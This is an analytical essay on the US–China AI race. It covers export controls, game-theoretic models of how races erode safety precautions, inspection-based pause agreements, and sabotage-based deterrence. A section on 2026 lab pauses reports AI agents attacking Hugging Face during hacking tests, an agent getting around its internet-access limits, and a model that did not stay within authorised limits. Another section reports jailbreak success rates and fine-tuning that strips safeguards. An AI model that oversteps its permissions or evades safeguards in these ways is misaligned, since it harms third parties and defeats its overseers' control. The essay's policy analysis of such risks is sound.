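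Controls have therefore probably sped up the use of Chinese equipment and research into substitutes. The evidence that they sped up China's most advanced chipmaking is much weaker, because they also took away foreign parts and expert help. China would have become somewhat more self-reliant even without the controls. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (Chen and Esposito, 2026) found that China's share of the science behind its own patents rose from 1 per cent in 2000 to 26 per cent in 2025, passing the American share in 2021.

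Lifting the controls would probably not restore China's former dependence on American technology. YMTC started replacing American equipment before it had to, and Beijing discouraged purchases of the H200 after Washington allowed them. Chinese buyers now have to consider whether a future American government would cut them off again.

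## What the race does to safety precautions

Safety precautions slow a developer down, whether they involve testing a model before release, researching how to keep it under control or holding back a system that nobody understands well enough. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that an American attempt to reach AGI before China could lead to a race to the bottom on safety practices and regulation. In the worst case, people would lose control of AI far more capable than themselves, which would be as bad for the winner as for the loser.

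A shared danger gives even bitter rivals some reason to be careful. How careful they are depends largely on how close the race is and how much each side would mind losing.

### How much safety a lead allows

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

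A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its *enmity* towards that team. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader's capability exceeds the follower's by *D*. If the follower lets the leader win, it gets 1 − *e* with probability *s*, or *s*(1 − *e*) on average. To overtake, it must cut its own safety level to just below *s* − *D*, so winning is worth about *s* − *D* to it. The follower overtakes if

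*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*),

which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it chooses

*s* = *D*/*e*,

or complete safety if *D* is at least as large as *e*.

If *D* is 0.2 and *e* is 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. The follower chooses a safety level of 0.2, just low enough to match the leader's score. Its payoff from losing is 0.2, and it would get no more by cutting its precautions further and winning. But its readiness to race stops the leader from taking more care. If both chose complete safety, the leader would still win, and its payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1 and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.5.

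### When restriction makes the leader more careful

A leader that restricts its technology hopes to increase *D* but may also increase *e*. The numbers in the table are invented and do not come from Armstrong and colleagues.

| Situation | Lead *D* | Enmity *e* | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any restriction | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Restriction widens the lead only | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
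| Restriction also raises enmity | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Restriction raises enmity to the maximum | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| Leader shares some technology instead | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 50% |

In this model, restriction makes the leader safer only if it increases the lead by a larger percentage than it increases enmity. If both rise by half, the leader's safety stays the same. Sharing can make the race safer even though it narrows the lead, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest it as a way to build trust, along with joint projects and common aims.

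In RAND's model, second place is worth something because the loser can adopt the winner's invention. A restriction that prevents this makes losing worse, which raises enmity (*e*) as hostility would, even if the rivals don't hate each other. Easy copying lowers *e* by making defeat less bad, but it also narrows the lead, so it could lead to either more or fewer precautions.

Nobody has measured *D* or *e* for the United States and China. But four years of American export controls have not clearly widened the American lead in AI models, and China's restrictions on minerals suggest that relations have not improved. If the controls have raised enmity without widening the lead, this model implies that they have made American developers less careful.

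A wider lead may also be dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so a follower that is far behind does no harm. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, instead ask when states deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. They find that a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high, because a moderately hostile follower uses the risky technology only if it catches up, while a bitterly hostile one may be willing to take the risk earlier.

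### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that do not know how large the lead is. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *µ*, and a higher *µ* means that skill matters more relative to cutting corners.

Suppose two teams are racing and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Cutting safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by *µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But half the time the team would have won anyway, and the cut only increases the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*µ* = 1/2, so each team chooses a safety level of *s* = *µ*/(2*e*), up to a maximum of 1.

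If each team knows only its own capability, a team with capability *x* chooses safety level *s* = *x*/(1 + *e*), capped at 1, so weak teams take the most risk. If both capabilities are public, the earlier formula applies. The table gives the average chance of disaster for some invented values.

| Enmity *e* | Highest capability *µ* | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both know both |
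|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The race is always safest when neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. When teams know only their own capability, a careless team usually wins only if both teams are weak. If each also knows the other's, even two very strong teams will cut precautions when they are close in capability.

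More teams usually make the race more dangerous. With five teams instead of two, the second row of the table changes to 60, 67 and 67 per cent. The exception is a race in which skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. If *µ* is 5 and *e* is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and about 1 per cent with five, because a weak, careless team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

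All these results assume that the team with the highest score is certain to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If two states have scores *k*<sub>1</sub> and *k*<sub>2</sub>, the first wins with probability

e<sup>*mk*<sub>1</sub></sup> / (e<sup>*mk*<sub>1</sub></sup> + e<sup>*mk*<sub>2</sub></sup>),

where e is the base of natural logarithms and *m* is how decisive a lead is. A state whose score is 0.2 higher has a 55 per cent chance of winning if *m* is 1 and an 88 per cent chance if *m* is 10. Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting precautions then does more to improve a state's chances.

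Luck also affects whether knowing rivals' capabilities makes a race safer. States that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut safety precautions drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. AI developers change places in the rankings so often that a small lead does not seem very decisive, which is an argument for openness about capabilities. But a small lead would become decisive if AI research began to accelerate itself.

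Ignorance is also less safe when governments guess badly. The teams in the first model know the true range of capabilities, so they do not systematically overestimate each other. But during the Second World War, American scientists overestimated Germany's progress towards a nuclear bomb. Albert Einstein, who had urged Roosevelt to act, later told *Newsweek* that he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail. The project continued even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely, but some worry remained until the first test.

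Emery-Xu and colleagues add that a race becomes more dangerous if safety depends heavily on the eventual loser as well as the winner. Each state then bears only part of the danger its own carelessness creates, and hopes that the other will be careful. Shared computer networks could have this effect in AI, because a flaw in one country's system can cause damage in another.

### An experiment with a two-player race

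Direct evidence of how people behave in such races is scarce. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and put them in pairs. Each person played a company developing a technology and chose Safe or Unsafe in every round. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. It earned 2.4 points if the rival chose Safe and 2 if the rival chose Unsafe, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe.

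The race lasted at least five rounds, and after the fifth there was a 20 per cent chance that each round would be the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points, or the two split the prize if they were level. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

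The incentives to cheat a little were very strong, as a calculation for a race of nine rounds, the average length, illustrates.

| Maximum risk | Both always choose Safe | Both always choose Unsafe | One Unsafe choice against a rival who is always Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 points | 61 points | 109 points |
| 60% | 59 points | 27 points | 103 points |
| 90% | 59 points | 7 points | 99 points |

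Even at the highest risk, a player who chooses Unsafe for a single round against a careful rival wins the whole prize with only a 10 per cent chance of a setback. But if both players always choose Unsafe, they lose nearly everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but they found no difference. People's general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either. The group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, added later, chose Unsafe somewhat more often than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation. One caption in the paper reports the opposite, but the statistical tables and the discussion both show that low risk went with more Unsafe choices.

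The rival's previous choice mattered most. In the main analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. A player with a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe after the rival chose Safe would have about a 70 per cent chance after the rival chose Unsafe.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to 57 per cent. This result is barely significant (*p* = 0.048) when the analysis adjusts for each player's first choice, and not significant (*p* = 0.113) when it does not. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again, possibly because Unsafe choices had put them ahead.

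Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, which makes a chance finding more likely. They also caution that these associations do not establish causes. The players risked only their own points, whereas an AI disaster would also harm other people. Members of the public playing for a few minutes may behave quite differently from a government with advisers and years to decide. The experiment is decent evidence that people respond to unsafe behaviour by behaving unsafely themselves, but poor evidence that a follower is more reckless than a leader.

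### Competition at home

A government that wants to use its lead to be more cautious also has to deal with its own firms. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories in one country that share the danger of a catastrophe but compete for a commercial prize. The model covers a *takeoff period*, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

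In Gan's model, racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months. If a rule set the same research effort for all of them, at the level best for them jointly, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 per cent to 6 per cent. Gan takes the 75 per cent figure from an example by the AI Futures Project and uses it as an illustration, not an estimate.

The laboratories race partly because each gets the full benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the danger. The contest for first place is usually a bigger cause. Removing the contest before the other cause closes over 90 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. That share depends on which cause is removed first, and the average over both orders is 65 per cent.

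If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its competitors slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets much less than the full reduction in risk. If all three published their discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and they would all slow to the common pace without any rule. But real laboratories publish late and keep many discoveries to themselves. Immediate publication would also give their discoveries to foreign rivals, who have no obligation to slow down.

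### Does a lead buy time for caution?

Amodei and others who favour restriction argue that a longer lead gives the leader time to be careful. In Armstrong's model, the leader always uses the time that way, because winning is the only reason to cut precautions. A real leader could use it differently, because its firms want to beat each other and earn more revenue, and its government may prefer to turn a small lead into a large one.

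In Gan's model of a leading country and a follower, danger comes both from using a capable AI system and from training a stronger one. Safety research reduces both dangers, and a year of it at the normal pace cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. The follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader.

The table gives the chance of a global catastrophe under several policies for the leader while the follower races. In the first column of results, the danger ends everywhere once either country completes the takeoff period, for example because its AI can defend against the other's. In the second, the danger lasts until both countries have finished.

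| Leader's policy | Danger ends with the first to finish | Danger ends when both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, with all compute going to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Full speed, but with a quarter of compute for safety | 57% | 99% |
| Slower from the start, with a quarter of compute for safety | 41% | 86% |
| 12-month pause, with research compute moved to safety | 29% | 94% |

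A year's pause by the leader cuts the risk by 51 percentage points if the year goes to safety research, but by only 9 if it goes to serving customers. A leader that does not slow down but puts a quarter of its compute into safety does better than one that pauses and learns nothing. A longer lead therefore makes caution possible, but it contributes much less to safety than the work done during that time.

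The figures in the second column are much worse, because the follower later develops equally dangerous AI while knowing less about safety. Gan calculates that the 94 per cent in the last row would fall to 47 per cent if the follower adopted half of the leader's safety progress. A leader that restricts access to its chips and models may therefore still benefit from publishing its safety research, provided that the research does not also help the follower build stronger models.

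The United States probably could not pause for a year without losing its lead, because in Gan's analysis a follower with China's compute would catch up with the leader in about eight months.

### Domestic rules that raise the global risk

Some domestic safety rules can backfire when the other country keeps racing. Gan examines two. A *monthly risk ceiling* slows development just enough to keep the danger below a set limit, and shifts the freed compute to safety research. An *R&D-model lag* requires a laboratory to do its research with a months-old model, which slows the feedback from AI to AI research.

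| Rule | Risk from the leader alone | Global risk while the follower races |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 80% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 65% | 97% |
| R&D-model lag | 68% | 87% |

Both rules make the leader safer if one ignores the follower, but they raise the global risk because they slow the leader in the second half of the capability scale, where most of the danger is concentrated. At full speed, the leader passes through this stage in about three months. Slowing the leader here gives the follower time to reach a similar level with less safety knowledge. The follower's contribution to the global risk rises from 13 percentage points to 47 under the ceiling and 36 under the lag.

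A leader that slows down from the beginning avoids much of this problem, because it builds up safety knowledge before its models become very dangerous. Governments may find this hard because they are more likely to act once the danger is obvious. In this model, that is when a leader loses the most by slowing down alone.

The result depends on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger for everyone, which makes a delay by the leader look worse. If the danger instead lasts until both countries finish, the global risk is 99 per cent without a rule, 99 per cent with the ceiling and 97 per cent with the lag, so the rules do almost no good but no harm either. Gan's calculation is a good reason to consider foreign competitors when designing a safety rule, but it does not show that American safety rules would make the world more dangerous.

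### What the laboratories did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The new policy makes caution depend on the size of the lead, as in Armstrong's model. This is defensible, because one laboratory's restraint achieves little if the others carry on. But the leading American firms are so close together that a policy like this will rarely require any of them to hold back.

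Laboratories nevertheless paused some work in the summer and autumn, mostly after something had gone wrong. In July, OpenAI's AI agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then stopped part of its training for two weeks and, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after that run restarted. Anthropic halted external hacking tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

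In September, OpenAI suspended more work on its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access. Reuters also reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests. By November, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI on the Epoch index. OpenAI's caution may have contributed, though Anthropic may simply have built a better model.

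These pauses are evidence against the simplest version of the race to the bottom, since OpenAI gave up a release while its competitors were close behind. They are weaker evidence that leaders will use a lead to be cautious. The companies were reacting to failures that could have driven away customers or brought in regulators, and the August pauses lasted only weeks.

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposed placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to bringing in evaluators without waiting for others. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that commitment, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* (2026). Evaluators can discover dangers and make them harder to hide, but they do not slow anyone down by themselves.

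The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September, has the same weakness. It commits the companies to safety controls and audits but contains no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model of competing laboratories, such an agreement does not slow the race, because each company still gains as much by going faster. The accord could reduce the danger if its audits led to more safety work. In the model, making every laboratory spend a quarter of its compute on safety would lower the risk from 75 to 54 per cent, though a common limit on speed would lower it much further.

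### Safeguards in copied models

Critics of distillation plausibly expect that a follower that copies a leading model may get its abilities without its safeguards. A developer who wants a model that programs better collects answers to programming tasks, which the teacher model rarely refuses, so the student model is trained on few examples of refusing dangerous requests. Further training can also damage existing safeguards. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that training on ordinary, harmless instructions made models more willing to answer harmful ones.

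Tests have found weak safeguards in DeepSeek's models. In September 2025, the American government's CAISI reported that the safest DeepSeek model it tested complied with 94 per cent of clearly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. CAISI is independent of the companies, but the American government is a party to the dispute.

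The technology company Cisco had found something similar in January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 failed to block any of 50 harmful requests. But in the same test Meta's Llama 3.1, an American open-weight model, failed 96 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's o1-preview failed 26 per cent. So weak safeguards were not limited to Chinese models or to models allegedly copied from others. DeepSeek may have spent less on safeguards. To find out how much copying itself weakens them, researchers would need to compare otherwise similar models trained with and without another model's answers. The tests are more than a year old, and safeguards may have changed since.

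Once a model's weights are published, anyone can train it further to remove its refusals, even if its developer took great care over them. Restricting distillation would not prevent this.

A leader's safeguards protect the public only until a similarly capable model is available without them. For hacking skills, AISI's comparison of open and closed models suggests that this takes about four to seven months. A leader that withholds a dangerous model can use those months to help software companies repair the flaws the model has found. If the leader only waits, it gains little, because attackers will soon have a model that can find the same flaws.

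## What the race does to international cooperation

A country that slows down alone has to speed up again before its rival overtakes it, so two countries can slow down for longer if they do it together. In Gan's simulations, a one-year pause by both countries, with safety research continuing, lowers the chance of a global catastrophe to 27 per cent, only slightly below the 29 per cent from a one-year pause by the leader alone. A two-year joint pause lowers it to 7 per cent, but only to 79 per cent if the danger lasts until both countries have completed the takeoff period.

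### Two readings of the race

In a prisoner's dilemma, a country would break a promise to hold back even if it were certain its rival would keep its own, so an agreement needs inspections and penalties. Reassurance might be enough in a *trust dilemma*, where each country would rather hold back if it were sure the other would too, and advances only because it is unsure.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that the choice between racing and pausing depends largely on how bad states think a disaster would be. In their model, a state can pause to make its AI safe, or race towards superintelligence with a 15 per cent risk of losing control of it. A disaster may harm a state more than winning the race would benefit it.

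In a simplified version, a safe victory is worth 1, second place is worth 0 and a disaster is worth −*C* to both states. If both pause or both race, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, an invented figure. If the winner raced, there is a 15 per cent chance of disaster.

When its rival pauses, a state gets 0.5 by pausing and 0.8 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*) by racing, so pausing is better if *C* is more than 1.5. When its rival races, pausing is better only if *C* is more than 7.5. The table gives both thresholds for other beliefs.

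| What both states believe | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma | Each pauses whatever the other does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% risk, second place worth 0 | *C* below 1.5 | *C* from 1.5 to 7.5 | *C* above 7.5 |
| 15% risk, second place worth 0.5 | *C* below 0.25 | *C* from 0.25 to 3.25 | *C* above 3.25 |
| 5% risk, second place worth 0 | *C* below 6.5 | *C* from 6.5 to 27.5 | *C* above 27.5 |

In a trust dilemma, the more a state fears disaster, the less sure it needs to be that its rival will pause. With the beliefs in the first row, a state that sets *C* at 2 should pause only if it is at least 73 per cent sure that its rival will. If it sets *C* at 5, it needs to be only 15 per cent sure.

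As in RAND's model, the value of second place also matters. A leader that denies its rival the technology lowers that value, which can turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. In the table, this happens if *C* is 1 and the value of second place falls from 0.5 to 0.

Roussel and colleagues find, as Armstrong and colleagues did, that states are most likely to race when they are almost level. If the gap is wider, a confident leader may pause while a desperate follower races. Doubt about whether superintelligence is possible makes pausing more attractive, since neither state can count on winning.

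They believe that fear of losing control is growing, and cite polls in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed building superintelligence until developers can show that it is safe. Two of the paper's seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban, and the paper has not yet been peer reviewed. Polls also reveal little about what governments believe. Trump told reporters in November that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI. If he means this, he sees second place as nearly worthless. At his September summit with Trump, Xi put more emphasis on human control, according to Business Today's *Trump Xi meet*. But China is behind and would gain if the United States slowed down, so his words are weak evidence that China would slow down too.

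### Rivals that watch each other

States can also change course when they see what a rival does. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change their speed of development at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate that neither firm controls. The firms risk a disaster that would permanently end both their profits, but only if AI capabilities exceed what safety research can handle.

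Suppose profits grow by 20 per cent a year when both firms race, and safety research advances half as fast as the firms could. Slowing to the pace of safety research then reduces each firm's annual profit growth by 10 percentage points. Both firms are better off slowing down if racing carries the equivalent of a constant disaster risk of more than 10 per cent a year.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two outcomes, racing and pacing, and find that only racing is stable when the risk is low and only pacing is stable when it is high. When the risk is moderate, both are stable, so the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster safety research makes pacing easier but does not rule out a race.

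Under the two economists' pacing strategy, a firm that is behind keeps racing until it catches up, while the leader may pause and let it catch up. It would be hard to persuade the US government to adopt this strategy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the United States "must stay ahead". The economists also write about firms that care only about profit, and suggest that their results might apply to the United States and China. Governments have more to lose in a disaster than such firms do, which should make restraint easier.

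Secrecy makes restraint harder. A firm that can hide new capabilities for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it is more tempted to break an arrangement to hold back. Two governments that agreed to pause would face the same problem.

### An agreement with inspections

Gan models a pause that either country could break in secret. Each country values survival at 1 and control over the most powerful AI at 4, and expects half of that control unless one country advances while the other pauses. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. Gan chose all these numbers for illustration.

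Mutual restraint is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and an unanswered breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. The other payoffs follow in the same way.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5 each | Leader gets 0.6, follower gets 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | Leader gets 3.2, follower gets 0.6 | 1.0 each |

Without inspections, an agreement to stop development is a prisoner's dilemma. Inspections help because a country that discovers a breach in time can start developing again. Its threat to do so is believable because it gets 1.0 from racing and only 0.6 from waiting. The country that cheated then also gets 1.0 instead of 3.2.

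The *response window* is the time a country has to answer a rival's secret advance before it loses its position. If inspectors would discover a breach at an average rate of *m* times a month and the window is *w* months, the cheat stays hidden long enough with probability e<sup>−*mw*</sup>. Its average payoff is

1.0 + 2.2 × e<sup>−*mw*</sup>.

Cheating brings no net gain if this is no more than 2.5, which requires *mw* to be at least 0.383. A 32 per cent chance of discovery within the window is enough to meet that condition.

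Inspections lower each country's payoff by 27*m*, while cooperation raises it by only 1.5 compared with a race, so neither country will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Together, the two limits require a window of at least 0.383/0.056, or 6.89 months using unrounded figures. If the window is shorter, the inspections needed to deter cheating lower each country's payoff by more than cooperation raises it.

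### Why the window shrinks

At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen position, so the leader has a 12-month window. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, for example to serve customers. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a secret programme that starts later has to make the same progress but has far more compute.

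| Months into the pause | Leader's response window | Cost of enough inspections | Cooperation after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, both countries would prefer to race and get 1.0, even though the leader's capability lead has not changed since the first day.

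Halving the cost of inspections extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it rules the agreement out from the start. If restarting development takes two months, cooperation lasts only until month 10.9. Faster growth in compute also shortens cooperation. In this model, an agreement that stopped both countries from adding chips would keep the window from shrinking, but it would also prevent them from expanding their AI services.

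The AI Futures Project has proposed a much longer pause, from 2035 to 2040, during which inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. The pause would probably need either a limit on new chips or cheaper inspections than Gan assumes.

The 18.9 months illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast. Mutual racing also remains stable, so the countries may still race even when cooperation is possible. Inspections just good enough to deter cheating would still miss 68 per cent of breaches until it was too late. To reduce that to 10 per cent at the start of the pause, each country would have to spend about 5.2, more than three times what it gains by cooperating. A nervous government might refuse an agreement that is safe according to the model.

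Gan also assumes that being overtaken during the pause is a decisive loss. In the simulations, the leader would still finish first if it restarted after a 36-month pause, so the assumption makes sense only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, such as in a war.

Greater fear of disaster can make a country more willing to sign an agreement but less willing to enforce it. If the risk of disaster in a race is 80 per cent, as in Gan's simulations, rather than the 40 per cent used in the game, the leader would rather stay paused than restart in response to a breakout, so its threat to restart is not believable. After about six months of safety research, the risk falls enough to make the threat believable, and cooperation is possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

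### A follower that no longer needs to copy

Gan compares followers that all start six months behind and initially advance at the same speed, but rely on copying to different degrees. The most important result for a policy of restriction is the one for a follower that relies less on copying.

| Share of progress from copying | Speed of own research relative to the leader's | Window at the start | Last month when cooperation is possible |
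|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 13% | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
| 61% | 27% | 9.1 months | 8.0 |
| 41% | 42% | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| 0% | 71% | 6.0 months | Never |

Copying slows down as the follower closes the gap, but the follower's own research does not, and it gets faster as compute grows. If a follower secretly advances during a pause, the leader therefore has much less time to respond when that follower relies on its own research than when it relies on copying, even if the two kinds of follower looked equally strong when the pause began.

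China may be closer to the 41 per cent case than to the 81 per cent one, because its share of compute would let it do research at about 38 per cent of the leader's speed. Cooperation would then be possible only until about month 4, an estimate interpolated between the rows.

Restriction could make an agreement harder if it pushes China to replace copying with its own research, though Gan does not draw this inference. Chinese chip factories could also make an agreement harder by letting China's compute grow beyond American control. They would make inspection harder too, because the United States can learn a good deal about Chinese compute from the sales records of Nvidia and TSMC, but would have to rely on Chinese declarations for Huawei chips.

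The inference depends on China making up what it loses. Until then, restriction makes China take longer to catch up, so it may help an agreement signed soon but harm one signed ten years later. The evidence that American controls have sped up China's most advanced chipmaking is also weak, so the inference is a reason to worry about restriction but not a strong case against it.

A larger lead can also make the follower less willing to cooperate. If the leader expects 60 per cent of control in an open race instead of half, the follower gains less from mutual restraint, and the last possible date for cooperation moves from month 18.9 to month 2.9.

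### What inspectors learn

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal so much that they threaten the inspected state's security. In the 1990s, American intelligence used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to spy on Saddam Hussein's security services. Iraq had illegal weapons programmes to hide, but it also had reason to fear that honest disclosure would help its enemies attack it.

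Gan's inspection costs include only resources and leave out the damage from exposed secrets. Suppose this damage reduces each country's gain from cooperation by 0.4, a figure invented for illustration. That leaves 1.1 to cover inspections, the necessary window rises to 9.4 months, and the agreement fails at about month 9.

This problem is especially difficult for AI because training methods are easy to copy. An inspector who reads a laboratory's code to check that it is not training a stronger model may learn how to train one. Inspectors who only count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use learn less about methods, but they cannot easily tell a secret training run from service to customers. Their inspections also show a rival which buildings it would need to attack in a war. Inspectors could instead install sealed devices that report only whether a data centre's chips have exceeded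 an agreed limit. Both governments would have to trust these devices, so neither could let the other build them alone.

### Sharing safety research

The two countries could also commit to the same amount of safety research. In Gan's model, this makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable, so cooperation lasts until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9. The model assumes that safety research does not help anyone build stronger AI.

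Sharing safety research sometimes helps a rival build more capable AI. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements teach a model which answers are better, partly to make AI follow human intentions. The method also helped turn language models into useful chatbots, so a government that shared something similar would be helping its rival build a better product. Sharing tests for dangerous abilities can also reveal sensitive information. For example, a detailed test of a model's ability to help build a biological weapon shows the reader which steps are hard.

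Some safety methods are less risky to share. In the early 1960s, American officials publicly described coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, partly so that the Soviet Union would adopt them. The locks made accidents and theft less likely without making Soviet weapons more powerful. In AI, methods for protecting model weights from criminals or for reporting accidents could be similarly safe to share. However, better protection of Chinese weights would also make it harder for American intelligence to discover a secret advance.

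### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher way to enforce restraint in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that a state that saw a rival nearing dominance through AI would sabotage the rival's project, first by hacking its training runs and, if that failed, perhaps by attacking its data centres. If each state knows this, neither should try to dominate. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear attacks in the Cold War. Fudenberg and Koh note that the AI Futures Project has also outlined how threats to data centres could sustain cooperation.

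In Gan's game, a believable threat of sabotage would strengthen an agreement by making cheating less attractive. If a player caught cheating ends up with 0.5 instead of 1.0, the necessary window falls to 5.4 months and cooperation lasts almost 26 months instead of 18.9.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND criticised the proposal in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). One weakness is that sabotage has to come before the rival's AI project succeeds, and nobody knows exactly when that will be. A frightened government may attack too soon, or attack a project that was never going to give its rival dominance. Nuclear deterrence differs because a state with nuclear-armed submarines can retaliate after an attack, so it has no need to strike early.

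Sabotage may also achieve little. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. An AI developer can guard against sabotage by keeping copies of its model weights and spreading its work over many sites. Missiles would do more damage, but firing them at data centres in the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear power.

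Supporters can reply that states can already hack each other's laboratories, so it is better to discuss the limits in advance. This is a good argument for agreeing which attacks are off limits, but a weaker one for relying on sabotage, because a state could use the same hacking tools against a rival that was keeping its promises.

### Chips as bargaining material

A leader can offer to relax its export controls in return for restraint, and a follower can offer minerals or market access. An offer to relax controls has value only if the leader would otherwise keep them and can be trusted to lift them. China's lack of interest in Nvidia's H200 chip suggests that access to American chips has already lost some of its value as a concession.

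Offering chips in exchange for a pause is also awkward because the extra chips shorten the response window. Gan calculates that a follower that had as much compute as the leader and did no copying would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too short for cooperation at the usual inspection cost. The United States could reduce this danger by allowing the extra chips only in data centres that inspectors can visit.

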